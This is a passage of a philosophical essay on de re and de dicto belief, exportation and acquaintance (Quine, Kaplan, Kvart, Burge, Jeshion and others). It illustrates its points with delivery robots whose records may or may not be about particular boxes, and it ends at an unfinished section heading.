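For Kaplan, having an opinion about who Ortcutt is means believing a sentence of the form "α is Ortcutt", where α is vivid. On his reading, Hintikka differs from him mainly over people who don't exist. If Ralph has a detailed belief in Santa Claus, Hintikka accepts "there is someone whom Ralph believes to be Santa Claus", but the "someone" is then a character in Ralph's inner story. Hintikka rejects "there is someone who is Santa Claus and whom Ralph believes to be Santa Claus", because "who is Santa Claus" lies outside the belief clause and concerns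 the real world. An engineer needs the same distinction when a robot keeps a detailed record of an obstacle that was only a reflection in a glass door.

After first withdrawing exportation altogether, Quine returned to a restricted form of it in *Intensions revisited* (1977). *Relational Belief* gives the rule as follows:

S believes that a is F.

There is someone whom S believes to be a.

So S believes of a that it is F.

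Quine also suggests "S knows who a is" as the second premise. Salmon adds that the rule needs a third premise, that a exists, which Quine overlooked even though he had given empty names as one reason for rejecting the old rule.

The rule has two more serious problems. Its second premise is itself a de re report, so an investigator can't use the rule to establish her first de re report. The premise is also too weak. Suppose Ralph comes to think that his dentist is the shortest spy, when the shortest spy is really a stranger in Lisbon. The dentist is then someone whom Ralph believes to be the shortest spy, which satisfies the premise. The rule implies that Ralph believes of the stranger that he is a spy, although Ralph has never heard of him.

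Kvart argues that knowing who someone is has little to do with having a belief about that person. A thief snatches a woman's purse and runs. She doesn't recognise him, but she can still see him in the crowd. If a friend who also saw the theft asks whether she has any idea who the thief is, she should say no. If the friend was looking the other way, she can say, "Yes, there he is!" and point. Whether she has an opinion about who he is depends on what her friend knows. But in both versions she believes of the thief that he took her purse, and it would be strange if this depended on where her friend was looking.

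In that case she has a belief about someone without knowing who he is. Kvart also describes the reverse case, in which the only survivors of a nuclear war are an old woman and a young couple, who decide to call their next child Newperson 1. The old woman knows who Newperson 1 is, in the sense that she knows who the parents will be and what they have planned. She also knows enough genetics to predict the child's eye colour. But the couple have not yet conceived the child, and Kvart denies that the old woman already has beliefs about that particular person.

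Kvart makes a similar case against requiring vividness. Two friends look at the same bird. One, a keen bird-watcher, notices a broken feather and a patch of colour, while the other forms only a meagre image. Both believe of this bird that it interrupted their conversation. In another example, a man hears that he could make a fortune in Tegucigalpa, but he has no interest in money and forgets about it. A few hours later his interests change and he can think of nothing else. The name has become vivid, but Kvart says the man had beliefs about the city all along.

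Salmon, in *Relational Belief*, rejects Kaplan's verdict on Holmes for much the same reason. From the clues at the scene, Holmes might conclude that the killer is an elderly bachelor who likes pasta and owns a sheepdog. Salmon counts this as a belief about the killer, even though Holmes has no opinion yet about who he is. Salmon and Kvart seem to be right. The police need more than a belief about the killer to arrest him, but that doesn't show that Holmes's belief isn't about him. Kaplan's third condition is a better test of how much a subject can do with a belief than of whom the belief is about.

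Being able to identify the object isn't a reliable test either. The philosopher D. E. Over proposed that a speaker may export a term if the believer can work out which object it refers to. Kvart's counterexample is a mother who has invited twenty children to her son's birthday party. She may have only a general belief that the tallest child in the room will need the biggest chair, but she can easily find that child by lining them all up. Similarly, when a robot retrieves the right parcel by weighing every parcel in the lobby, its success doesn't show that it already had a record about that parcel.

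According to Kvart, Hintikka, Kaplan and Quine all recognised that their conditions for exportation vary with the speakers' purposes and with what the person reporting the belief knows. Quine thought this was reason enough to do without de re reports of belief. He later allowed them some value as pointers to de dicto reports, which an investigator could check by questioning Ralph. Kvart instead keeps de re reports and drops the conditions that vary. He requires that the believer actually refer to the object by the term in question, which he holds depends partly on the causal history of the belief.

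### Keeping the rule without restrictions

Burdick criticises both Kaplan's and Hintikka's restrictions. He instead allows exportation without limits and gives up Quine's claim that (7) and (8) differ significantly. The shortest-spy argument is then no longer an objection, because on this view its conclusion adds little to its first line.

Ernest Sosa and Daniel Dennett also defended unrestricted exportation, but they used Paul Grice's observation that a true remark can suggest something false to explain why the conclusion sounds wrong. For example, if a courier has delivered all the parcels and says she has delivered some, she speaks truly but misleads her listener. On their view, "Ralph believes of the shortest spy that he is a spy" is likewise true but misleading, because it suggests Ralph has a suspect.

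Saul Kripke argued that this explanation can't cover everything the rule allows, using an example that Tayebi sets out. Ralph believes that Kim Philby is a spy, and he has at least one false belief, p. Since Ralph believes p, he will accept that the thing that is Philby if p, and the Eiffel Tower if not p, is a spy. But p is false, so this description denotes the Eiffel Tower. By exportation, Ralph believes of the Eiffel Tower that it is a spy. Almost everybody has some false belief, so exportation would give the same result for almost anybody who believes that Philby is a spy.

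Tayebi answers with a simpler case. At a party, Ralph watches Philby holding a martini glass and mutters, "The man drinking a martini is a spy." But Philby is drinking water, and the only man with a martini is Jerry, whom Ralph has never noticed. Unrestricted exportation seems to imply that Ralph believes of Jerry that he is a spy, but Tayebi says nobody would blame the rule for this. He uses Keith Donnellan's distinction between using a description attributively, to talk about whoever fits it, and referentially, to pick out someone the speaker already has in mind. Ralph has Philby in mind. If we report his belief using the description attributively, the report is false, because Ralph doesn't hold the general belief that whoever is drinking a martini is a spy. If we use it referentially, the report is true, but we can't replace the description with "Jerry" because it refers to Philby. Tayebi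 thinks Kripke's example goes wrong in the same way, since Ralph would use the long description only to pick out Philby.

This works better for the martini than for the Eiffel Tower. If Ralph is at all logical, he can deduce from his own beliefs that whatever fits Kripke's description is a spy, so he could also hold this as a general belief. Tayebi doubts that we should attribute this belief to Ralph, and replies that if we did, we would just have another shortest-spy case, which a defender of the rule can already explain. But earlier in the paper he agrees with Kripke that this explanation, which appeals to misleading remarks, can't be used for the Eiffel Tower. A defender of unrestricted exportation therefore has to accept a very strange report as literally true or find a reason to deny that Ralph has the general belief.

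It is harder to deny that software has such beliefs. Suppose a robot's database says that box 17 is fragile and, wrongly, that the lobby door is locked. An engineer asks whether "the thing that is box 17 if the lobby door is locked, and the lift if it isn't" is fragile. A program that can draw inferences will answer yes. If that answer is enough to make the two-place report true, unrestricted exportation implies that the robot represents the lift as fragile, because the door is unlocked and the description therefore picks out the lift.

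Tayebi also lists Quine's 1977 paper as a defence of unrestricted exportation. This is hard to reconcile with *Relational Belief*, which attributes a restricted rule to the same paper.

### Before exporting a term from a report about a machine

Suppose the robot that photographs boxes misread a door number, so that it photographed a box at door 8 with a warning label but recorded it as "door 3, fragile, label 4471". Another box, full of towels, is at door 3, and the robot has never been near it. The operator says that the robot represents that the parcel at door 3 is fragile, and wants to conclude that the robot represents a particular box as fragile.

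The evaluator has to check where the phrase "the parcel at door 3" comes from. Here it matches a field in the robot's own record, so the two-place report is accurate. If the operator had taken the phrase from a floor plan, it would show only how the operator picks out the box, and the evaluator would need other evidence for the two-place report. The evaluator must also confirm that exactly one parcel is at door 3, because if the courier left none, the term refers to nothing and cannot be exported.

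Both checks succeed, but the operator's conclusion is still wrong, because exporting the phrase would attribute fragility to the towels. The camera log shows that the record came from the box at door 8, so the evaluator should apply Kaplan's remedy and remove the mistaken door number. The photograph and label number that remain came from that box and fit only that box. She can now report that the robot represents the box as fragile and wrongly represents it as being at door 3, which is the error the operator needs to know about.

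For the robot that stayed in its dock, the log would lead back to a delivery rule, not to a box, so the evaluator should keep the report in its two-place form. If she accepts unrestricted exportation, she can still export the term, but she should say which rule she is using. Otherwise, a reader will assume that the robot has had some contact with the parcel.

Whether the record contains enough information is a separate question, and the answer depends on the task. A label number is enough to find the box in a courier's database, but not to guide a gripper to the handles. An evaluator who calls a record "sufficiently vivid" should therefore name the task and list the information the record supplies for it.

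## Burge's test of a contextual relation to the object

The evaluator learned from a camera log that the record marked "door 3" was about the box at door 8. She could not have learned this from the record alone. Burge's "Belief De Re" (1977) explains why by distinguishing two ways a thought can have an object. Ralph may think of whoever satisfies certain concepts, as when he thinks of the shortest spy. Or he may be related to a person in a way his concepts don't supply, as when he watches the man in the brown hat. Burge counts a belief as de re only if it involves a relation of this second kind, which he calls contextual. Perception is his central example, but he allows others.

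### An open sentence and its object

Burge characterises de re belief both by the logical form of the reports and by the nature of the beliefs. He calls the account of reports semantical, and it looks much like Quine's three-place form. Crawford (2018), in *Perceptual Demonstrative Thought*, writes it out for a case in which Ralph sees a wounded raccoon under a fern:

De dicto: B(Ralph, ⌜∃x Wounded(x)⌝)

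De re: B(Ralph, ⟨the raccoon under the fern⟩, ⌜Wounded(y)⌝)

B stands for belief, and the corner marks enclose its content. In the de dicto report, the content is "something is wounded", which is true or false as it stands. In the de re report, it is the open sentence "y is wounded", which is neither true nor false until we say what y is. The variable y represents a demonstrative element in Ralph's thought, like the word "that". The words in pointed brackets refer to the animal to which Ralph applies this element. The speaker chooses those words, so they aren't evidence of whether Ralph knows what a raccoon is.

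A speaker who wants to tell us how Ralph thinks of the animal can add his concepts to the content:

B(Ralph, ⟨the raccoon under the fern⟩, ⌜Wounded([y](Raccoon(y) ∧ UnderFern(y)))⌝)

Ralph now thinks, "That raccoon under the fern is wounded." The free variable remains because he is thinking of that raccoon, not of whichever raccoon happens to be under the fern. Quine put the object outside the belief clause to show which inferences we may draw from the report. Burge goes further and holds that the free variable also corresponds to something in the believer's thinking.

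Burge's other characterisation, which he calls epistemic, defines a de re attitude directly, as one that is not completely conceptualised. The content of a de dicto belief contains everything that determines which object, if any, the belief is about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* contrasts a de dicto example, "the shortest spy in all the world in 2019", with "that red sphere". Ralph may have many concepts of the sphere, but they don't settle which sphere he means. He also needs what Burge calls "an appropriate nonconceptual, contextual relation" to it.

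Burge calls the missing step application, an act or event in which a thinker, at a particular time, directs the demonstrative element of a thought at something. When Ralph sees the raccoon, the application succeeds because the animal is affecting his eyes. Crawford compares this to Bertrand Russell's distinction between knowing things by acquaintance and knowing them by description. But Burge's applications can fail and can reach ordinary physical objects, whereas Russell thought that acquaintance could not go wrong and reached only things like experiences and universals.

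The role of application is clearest in the conditions under which a thought is true. Burge states these for sentences containing a demonstrative and extends them to thoughts. For a robot's record, a simplified version would be:

If the robot applies "y is fragile" to x at time t, then the record is accurate at t if and only if x is fragile.

The part before "then" supplies the object, x. An investigator will not find x by studying, however carefully, what "fragile" means in the robot's software.

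Crawford argues that application is not a disguised description, so "that raccoon" is not short for "the object causing this visual experience". When he looks out of the window and thinks "that raccoon is wounded", he isn't thinking about causes or about his own experience. People learn to think about their experiences only after they can think about the things around them, and small children can think "that one" without having a concept of causation. This seems right. The raccoon has to cause Ralph's experience, but Ralph doesn't have to represent that it does. Similarly, a box can be the source of camera frame 812 without the robot storing the phrase "whatever caused frame 812".

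The two characterisations usually go together, but Burge accepts that we can give de re reports of de dicto attitudes. The captain did this when he told Smith that the commanding officer wanted him to go first. In *Other Bodies*, Burge therefore reserves "de re" for attitudes in which we "unavoidably" characterise the subject as related to the object. The officer's wish doesn't qualify, because we can describe it completely without mentioning Smith.

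A state can also be de re about one thing and descriptive about another. According to Crawford, Burge thinks that incomplete descriptions often need a contextual element to secure their reference. "The parcel at door 3" is incomplete, and the missing element is that the docked robot's scheduler is installed in this building. The entry is therefore arguably de re about the building, though it still picks out the parcel within the building by description alone.

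### Which kind of belief comes first

In "Belief De Re", Burge argued that de re belief is more basic than de dicto belief. He claimed that anyone who has de dicto beliefs must also have de re beliefs, but that someone could have de re beliefs without any de dicto ones. Many philosophers at the time hoped instead to define de re belief in terms of de dicto belief, as Kaplan had.

The claim that de dicto beliefs require de re ones can be defended with an argument that draws on Burge's later work:

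1. To believe that some parcels are fragile, a subject needs the concepts of a parcel and of fragility.
2. A subject's concepts are concepts of things in its surroundings only if the subject has causal relations with those surroundings, either directly or through other people.
3. Causal relations aren't enough by themselves, since a doormat has them too. The subject must be able to use at least some concepts on things it encounters, for instance by taking that thing to be a parcel.
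4. Taking that thing to be a parcel is a de re attitude.
5. So a subject with de dicto beliefs about its surroundings has some de re attitudes.

Step 2 is close to Burge's 2010 argument that states representing the environment depend partly on causal relations with it. Step 3 is the easiest to question. Burge accepts that someone can think about aluminium with no clear idea of what it looks or feels like, by relying on people who know more. The argument therefore can't require a de re attitude for every concept, only the weaker claim that nobody could get all their concepts second-hand. An opponent could reasonably ask why that would be impossible.

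The claim that de re beliefs don't require de dicto ones is easier to accept. Suppose an animal represents only what is in front of it, for example that this thing is moving or that it is food. Each of these states characterises a present object. The animal might be unable to represent that there is food somewhere, or to think of whichever berry is the ripest. In his later work, Burge also holds that perception doesn't depend on having concepts, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Origins of Objectivity*. This supports the priority of de re representation in general more directly than the priority of de re belief, because perceiving something doesn't require believing anything about it.

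Even if both claims are true, they don't imply that each de dicto belief comes with a de re belief about the same object, because they concern what a subject must be capable of. Ralph must have de re beliefs about some people to believe that the shortest spy is a spy, but he needn't have any about the shortest spy. Similarly, an engineer who grants that the docked robot's entry is a genuine de dicto representation can ask what the robot does represent de re, which might be its charging socket.

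### Two apples

In *Other Bodies*, Burge describes a man, Alfred, who believes of a sound apple that it is wholesome. If a rotten lookalike were in its place, Alfred would be wrong, though nothing inside him would be different. Burge concludes that Alfred's belief has the same content in both cases, and that he applies it to different apples. We can say that he has two different beliefs, but this doesn't imply any difference in his state of mind. The identity of the apple helps explain what Alfred does only through how he sees it, since he would bite either one. Burge compares this to knowledge, which depends partly on whether the belief is true. We can't tell from Alfred's state of mind alone whether he knows something, or which apple he is thinking about.

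We can turn the example into a swap test for machines. The investigator replaces an object with an indistinguishable one, holds the system's internal state fixed, and asks which object the state is about. The answer depends on when she makes the swap.

Suppose first that the courier had left the lookalike box of towels at door 3 from the start, instead of Mrs Okafor's vase. The robot that photographs boxes would have been in Alfred's position, because its record would have been the same but false. But the docked robot's entry, "parcel at door 3: fragile", would also have been false, because the towels would have been the parcel at door 3. A change from true to false therefore doesn't show that a state is de re.

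Suppose that the courier delivered the vase, the robot photographed it and drove away, and a thief then put the towels in its place. The robot's record came from the vase and is still about the vase, which is now in the thief's van. It correctly represents the vase as fragile and wrongly represents it as being at door 3. The docked robot's entry is about whichever parcel is at door 3, so it now wrongly represents the towels as fragile. The two robots' representations are therefore about different objects, even though both robots would drive to door 3 and lift the towels with the same care.

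When the first robot returns and photographs the towels, it forms a new state about them. If its software adds the new photograph to the old record, that record combines information from two boxes, much as Ralph's idea of a man might combine information from two people if he had mistaken them for one. Burge says that whether a thinker is making the same application over time depends on memory and on the thinker's sense of whether the referent has changed. On that standard, the robot may count as making one continuous application even if the box is switched without the robot detecting it. The investigator therefore shouldn't assume that the object is the same because its tracking number hasn't changed.

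So inspecting an internal state can't by itself show which object the state is about. Two robots of the same model could be in identical buildings, each facing a box that looks like the other's. Their memories could match bit for bit, yet each robot's record would be about the box in its own building. In practice, a log entry or a label number is often enough to identify the object, as with the box at door 8. But that log was useful because the evaluator knew which camera had produced it and where that camera had been, and a robot in a duplicate building could contain the same log.

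Inspecting the system can still show how it characterises an object, whether it stores that characterisation in a usable form, and whether it has something like a place for a particular object that its surroundings fill in. To find out what fills that place, the investigator has to look at the system's surroundings and history.

### When the content changes too

*Other Bodies* begins with the apples, but Burge's main argument is that a person's surroundings can also affect the content of thought. The line between what is inside and outside a subject is therefore less clear than Alfred's case suggests. Burge borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin-Earth is almost exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers and taps has the chemical structure XYZ instead of H₂O. Adam, who lives on Earth, has a counterpart on Twin-Earth with the same experiences and dispositions.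 Neither knows any chemistry, and each thinks, "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope."

According to Burge, Adam's hope that there is some water nearby differs in content from his counterpart's hope that there is some "twater", Burge's name for XYZ. Neither man is thinking of a particular lake, so this isn't another case of the same content applied to a different object. Putnam had suggested that "water" works like "this" or "here", which would have made it such a case. Burge replies that "water" in English always refers to H₂O, whereas "here" refers to different places on different occasions.

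This complicates the swap test. If the investigator changes only the box, she can treat the record's content as fixed and ask which box the robot applies it to. But if she imagines the robot in surroundings where every warning label has always meant "keep upright", the same stored number may no longer mean "fragile", in which case she would have changed the content as well as the box. To test which object a record is about, she should replace one object and keep the wider surroundings the same.

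### The five theses

Burge revised his account in 2009 and defended five theses about de re states. They use the term "attributive" for the part of a perceptual content that characterises an object, as a predicate does in a sentence. In "that red sphere", the word "red" expresses an attributive. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, the theses are:

1. Representing something always involves representing it as being some way.
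2. General attributives guide all perception and all perception-based belief.
3. Perceptual reference succeeds only if at least one attributive that the perceiver associates with the object is true of it.
4. Some perception-based states can yield beliefs with a priori warranty, that is, a warrant that doesn't come from experience, even though these beliefs aren't just truths of logic or mathematics.
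5. A state is de re if it refers without description and has the backing of a suitable competence. This is a general definition, and it covers cases outside perception as well.

Burge thinks a perceptual state has one element that singles out a particular thing and another that attributes a kind, property or relation to it. Either element can fail, but the first never works without the second. If the robot's software never distinguishes the box from the wall as a thing of some kind, it has no attributive element to guide reference to the box, however much light from the box reaches the camera.

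The requirement that some attributive be true is the most useful of the theses for testing a machine. The perceiver must stand in the right causal relation to the object and must also get something right about it. Suppose the robot takes a sleeping dog at door 5 for a brown cardboard box with a label. The dog is black, has no label and isn't made of cardboard, but the robot also correctly represents it as a single solid body that stays in one piece. So the robot has perceived the dog, though badly. If a flash of sunlight on the lens had caused the same report, then on Burge's view the robot would not have referred to the flash, because a flash isn't a solid body, a box or brown.

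A true attributive also fails Burge's test if it lacks the right cause. In Kvart's example of the foggy station, the observer's mental picture matches a man standing outside, but the man had no part in producing it. The picture fails both Burge's test and Kaplan's causal condition, though Burge requires less accuracy than Kaplan, since a single true attributive can be enough.

Perceptual reference still differs from description, even though it requires a true attributive. A description has to pick out its object from everything else, but "solid body" is also true of every parcel in the corridor. The causal relation connects the robot to the dog in particular. The true attributive distinguishes seeing the dog wrongly from not seeing it at all. It doesn't have to be the most noticeable attributive, or even the one that guided the robot's attention. If "box-shaped" made the robot stop at door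 5 and the dog isn't box-shaped, reference can still succeed through "solid body".

Arguably, the thesis about a priori warrant follows from this requirement. Burge's example is roughly "if that object exists, it is trackable and integral", said of something that perception presents as a trackable, integral body. If reference requires some attributive to be true, and this one is the most basic, we can know the conditional without checking the object. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being a trackable, integral body is the minimum for perceptual reference in general. That minimum is sensible for a parcel but seems too strong as a general rule, because Crawford lists shadows, rainbows, sounds and smells among the things we perceive and think about demonstratively.

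### The definition of a de re state

Burge's fifth thesis sets two conditions that a state must meet, and that together are enough, for it to be "autonomously (and proleptically)" de re with respect to a representational position in its content. Whatever occupies that position must refer nondescriptively, or purport to. The subject must also have an "epistemic competence" that supports the reference, by which it can attribute properties to the object in a way that is non-inferential, immediate and nondiscursive.

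A representational position is a place in the content where something stands for a thing, like the subject position in a sentence. One state can have several such positions. If the robot represents that box as heavier than the parcel at door 12, and it has never been near door 12, the state may be de re with respect to the box and descriptive with respect to the parcel. "Nondescriptively" means that the content doesn't pick out its object as whatever meets a condition. The content can still include attributives, such as "red" in "that red sphere".

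The "epistemic competence" in the fifth thesis is probably best understood as an ability to get things right about the object, whether or not the subject could explain or defend that ability. Burge's theory of knowledge suggests this reading. He holds that children are entitled to rely on their perceptual beliefs even though they lack the concepts to explain why. To be entitled, they need a natural capacity that is functioning properly and is reliable in the kind of environment that shaped it; reliability alone isn't enough.

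The remaining adjectives describe how the subject uses the competence. An attribution is non-inferential and immediate if the subject doesn't derive it from other beliefs, and nondiscursive if the subject doesn't have to reason its way to it. The robot that photographs a box can add "dented on the left" directly from the image. The docked robot can add "contains glass" to its entry only by applying the rule about Tuesday parcels, so it fails this part of the definition. Whether the first robot passes depends on whether a camera and an image classifier can amount to a competence of the right kind, which depends on what Burge requires of perceivers.

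"Autonomously" limits the definition to subjects who refer without relying on anyone else. "Proleptically" extends it to attempts at reference that fail. A proleptic description treats something as already achieved, as when a bride-to-be signs her married name. Likewise, a state can be proleptically de re because it purports to refer to a particular thing, even if nothing is there.

### Memory, other people and numbers

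Burge's theory allows de re thought about an object that the thinker does not perceive. Summaries of his view commonly make perception a requirement, which is a fair description of the clearest cases.

Memory is the most ordinary addition. Burge says that an application may be an act at a particular moment or a continuing disposition to such acts. Ralph still has a belief about the man in the brown hat after the man turns a corner. Likewise, if the robot's record counts as being about the box while the camera is pointing at the box, the record is still about the box after the robot turns away. The link to the box now depends on the stored record, so the investigator has to check that nothing has overwritten the record or merged it with another.

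A subject can also have a de re belief that depends on someone else's perception. Burge added "autonomously" to the definition because such a belief can be de re even when the requirement of a true attributive isn't met. Suppose Ralph watches the man in the brown hat and tells a colleague about him, but gets every detail wrong. The colleague may still have a belief about that man, even if nothing the colleague believes about him is true, because Ralph saw him. Similarly, if the first robot sends its record of the vase to the docked robot, the docked robot might acquire a state about the vase, which its own scheduling rules could never have given it. But the investigator would have to show that the message preserved the link to the vase and didn't just add another description to the schedule.

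Burge allowed for de re cases outside perception in 1977, and by 2007 he held that some thoughts about numbers and some thoughts about the contents of other thoughts are de re. Numbers can't be seen, and on his later view these thoughts contain no demonstrative element. Thinking of the number 3 still differs from thinking of the number of parcels in the lobby. Someone who thinks of 3 can tell at once that it is greater than 2, while someone who thinks of the number of parcels may not know whether it is, even if there are three.

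Thoughts about numbers also separate the two characterisations from 1977. Crawford points out that their contents seem to be completely conceptualised, although the thinker's relation to the number is not. *Other Bodies* had defined de re attitudes equally well by a contextual relation and by an indexical element, which depends on context as "this" and "here" do. That equivalence holds for parcels and people, but not for numbers. Showing that a program handles the number 3 correctly therefore does not show the kind of relation that would connect a robot to a box.

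### When nothing is there

Suppose the robot sees a reflection in the lobby's glass door and creates a record of a fragile box two metres ahead, where there is no box. Burge holds that the robot, or a person making the same mistake, could be in the same state as if there had been one. The content is the same and the subject makes an application, but the application picks out no object, so strictly speaking the state isn't de re. In Burge's view, being de re is generally not essential to a belief. A belief about a box could have been the same belief even if it had been about nothing.

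It is less clear whether the mistaken thought is false. Burge counts simple thoughts with an empty demonstrative as false, because they aren't true and he allows no third option. "That is fragile" is therefore false, and "it is not the case that that is fragile" is true. So he uses a logic in which a sentence containing a term can be true even if the term refers to nothing. Crawford objects that Burge's rule gives a condition for a thought's truth only if the thinker has succeeded in applying the thought to some x. Where there is no x, the rule gives no condition, and it is hard to see how a thought could be false without one. Crawford concludes that Burge seems willing to allow thoughts that have no truth conditions.

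For an evaluator, "false" would cover two errors that need different repairs. If the robot wrongly marks a real box as fragile, an engineer should correct the handling field. If the record came from a reflection, there is no box to describe, and she should delete the record.

On John McDowell and Gareth Evans's object-dependent theory, the same thought could not be present without its object, because the object helps determine which thought it is. If Ralph had seen a different but identical-looking raccoon, his thought would have had a different content. If he had been hallucinating, he would have had only the illusion of a demonstrative thought. McDowell argues that Burge's notation obscures this dependence by placing the object outside the content.

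Crawford defends a third view, on which the content of a demonstrative thought depends on the observable properties of the thing perceived, but not on which thing it is. Thoughts about two identical-looking raccoons therefore have the same content. Someone hallucinating a raccoon perceives nothing that has those properties, so the hallucination produces no demonstrative thought.

| Theory | If an identical-looking object had been there | If nothing had been there |
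|---|---|---|
| Burge | Same content, different object | Same content, no object |
| McDowell and Evans | Different content | No demonstrative thought |
| Crawford | Same content, different object | No demonstrative thought |

A related dispute concerns perception itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) distinguishes seeing a red object as it is, seeing a green object as red, and seeming to see a red object when there is none. Disjunctivists deny that the same account of conscious experience applies to all three. Burge argues that this conflicts with perceptual psychology, which he thinks is committed to a common kind of state whenever the sense organs are stimulated in the same way. *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?* (2019) defends a version of disjunctivism about knowledge against Burge's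 argument.

An engineer would probably side with Burge about the software, since a box and a reflection can produce the same camera input and therefore the same record. That doesn't refute McDowell, who could accept that the stored bits are the same but deny that they amount to the same thought. The swap test can remain neutral if "internal state" means the physical or computational state that an investigator can copy. On all three theories, that state alone doesn't determine which box, if any, the robot represents.

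### Questions for an investigator

Burge did not write a procedure for testing machines, but an investigator can turn his account into these questions:

1. Which part of the state is supposed to refer, and to what? The answer for the building may differ from the answer for the parcel.
2. Does that part pick out its object only as whatever meets a description?
3. If it doesn't, what connects the state to the object: current perception, a stored record, or information from another person or system?
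4. If the system relies on its own perception, is at least one thing that it attributes to the object true?
5. Can the system attribute further properties to the object directly, or must it derive them from general rules?
6. If an identical-looking object had been there from the start, which object would the state have been about? Which would it be about if someone had made the swap later?
7. Could the same internal state have arisen with no object there, and what evidence shows that there was one this time?

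## Disputes over contact with the object and the evidence of reports

Kaplan's causal condition and Burge's contextual relation both connect a thinker to the object of a thought. The general claim that a singular thought needs a causal or epistemic link to its object is called an acquaintance requirement. Some philosophers reject it because they think a description can be enough. Others accept it but think a link is not enough by itself. All sides argue from reports that sound true, but they disagree about whether a true report can show what kind of thought someone has. An evaluator who says that a robot's record is about a certain box implicitly takes a side in these disputes.

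### A planet found by calculation

In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Leverrier calculated from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there must be another planet, and astronomers first saw Neptune through a telescope later that year. Kripke suggested that Leverrier might have named the planet before anyone saw it, by stipulating that "Neptune" refers to the planet causing the irregularities. The description would fix what the name refers to without being its meaning, so Leverrier could sensibly think that Neptune might never have disturbed Uranus.

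McKinsey (2009), in *Thought by Description*, argues that Leverrier could already have had thoughts about Neptune itself, but he doesn't think a belief of the form "the F is G" is enough for this. Suppose that in 2003 Jones believed that the winner of the 2004 American presidential election, whoever that was, would be the Democratic candidate. Bush won, but Jones did not believe of Bush that he would be the Democratic candidate. McKinsey requires a further mental act, in which the thinker assumes that there is exactly one thing of some kind and then thinks something of *it*, as an angler might assume that just one fish got away and wish that he had caught it.

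This condition is easy to meet. Jones could assume that there will be exactly one winner and think, "And he'll be the Democrat." The principle then seems to imply that Jones believes of Bush that he'll be the Democrat, which is the result McKinsey wanted to avoid.

Donnellan objected that Leverrier would not have gained any knowledge of Neptune by naming it. He argued that if inhabitants of Neptune had watched Leverrier do so, they would have been wrong to conclude that he now knew their planet was disturbing Uranus. McKinsey replies that this conclusion would be true but misleading, because it suggests that Leverrier had some other way of identifying the planet. Leverrier could have removed this suggestion by adding that this was all he knew about Neptune. If he had then calculated the planet's mass and its distance from the sun, it would have been natural to say that he knew these things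 of Neptune, even though he would only have had more information of the same kind.

Neptune is a weaker counterexample to an acquaintance requirement than it looks, because astronomers had observed the effects of its pull on Uranus. Sawyer (2012), in *Cognitivism*, counts this as contact. She argues for "trace-based" acquaintance, which requires the thinker to perceive a trace that the object is responsible for, such as a footprint or a wobble in an orbit. Leverrier meets this requirement, at least if he is allowed to rely on other people's observations.

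Future objects are a harder problem, since they haven't left any traces. Kaplan's example is "Newman 1", a name for the first child born in the twenty-second century. Acquaintance theorists can deny that anyone now has singular thoughts about Newman 1, and few people will object. The same denial is harder to accept in Sosa's example of somebody who believes that a forthcoming meeting will be fruitless.

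### Labels and files

Semantic instrumentalists hold that anyone with a description that fits exactly one thing can have singular thoughts about it by stipulating a name for it. Tillman and Spencer, in *Semantic Stipulation and Knowledge De Re*, show how much this would allow. They imagine telling the US Department of Homeland Security that they know where Osama bin Laden is. Their answer is that he is at L, where "L" is the name they have just given to his exact location.

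Something has gone wrong, but it is hard to say what, because the speakers understand their own sentence, and people can normally believe what they understand and sincerely assert. Requiring causal contact with the object would not help. Leverrier could have guessed that a planet was disturbing Mars and named it "Spock". If that planet was the Earth, he had plenty of contact with it, but knowing that Spock disturbs Mars would have been no better than knowing that bin Laden is at L. An acquaintance theorist can reply that the contact must be the source of the thought, as Kaplan's causal condition requires, and that Leverrier's life on Earth was not his source for "Spock".

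Tillman and Spencer accept that people can form beliefs by stipulation, but they call such beliefs "informationally isolated" when the believer can't use them for the purpose at hand. A traveller who has read in a guidebook that a certain plant contains an antidote could answer a quiz question about it, but if he can't recognise the plant, he can't use it to save a poisoned friend, even if it is growing all around them.

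Suppose an engineer gives the docked robot a label, P3, and stipulates that it stands for the parcel at door 3. If stipulation is enough for machines too, the robot can now have singular representations of that parcel, although it can't do anything it couldn't do before. Whether or not an evaluator accepts this, she can list the purposes for which the label is useful. The robot can use P3 to plan a gentle grip at door 3, but P3 won't help it find the right parcel if somebody piles them all in the lobby.

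Robin Jeshion's theory, cognitivism, is more demanding. She holds that singular thoughts involve mental files, and that the mind opens a file only on an individual who matters to the thinker's plans, feelings or motives. Suppose a frightened student wonders whether the Unabomber, then unidentified, sent one of the packages in a university mail room. Jeshion says the student has a singular thought about him. The philosopher Gareth Evans stipulated the name "Julius" for the inventor of the zip, but Jeshion says he had no singular thought about the inventor, who didn't matter to him. Her theory doesn't require the object to exist. Leverrier posited another planet, Vulcan, to explain a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit, and Jeshion counts his thoughts about it as singular, although there is no such planet.

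Sawyer objects that significance comes in degrees, whereas a mind either opens a file or doesn't. A runner who sees large footprints on a beach and says "He has big feet" has at least a brief interest in whoever left them, yet Jeshion denies that this is a singular thought. Sawyer therefore distinguishes a thought's singular form from its success. A thought has singular form if it contains a place for an object, but it is a successful singular thought only if acquaintance connects it to an object that fills the place. Leverrier's thoughts about Vulcan had singular form but were unsuccessful, while the runner's thought succeeded. *Evidential Constraints on Singular Thought* offers a compromise, on which acquaintance isn't always necessary but a thinker can't create singular thoughts at will. There must be suitable evidence that the object exists, though that evidence may be misleading.

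To compare the theories, imagine that a robot finds a trail of polystyrene beads leading from the lift. It hasn't seen a damaged box, but it opens a record for one and plans a search. The beads may have come from a box or from a torn cushion. Its software also contains a label for the first parcel that will arrive next January. Whether the robot has the equivalent of a singular thought depends on the condition the evaluator applies:

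| Condition | Record, if the beads came from a box | Record, if they came from a cushion | Label for January's first parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the object | No | No | No |
| Acquaintance, including traces (Sawyer) | Yes | No, though the record has singular form | No |
| Significance (Jeshion) | Yes | Yes | Only if the parcel matters to the robot's plans |
| Stipulating a name | Yes | No, because there is no box | Yes, if a parcel arrives |

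### Contact without discrimination

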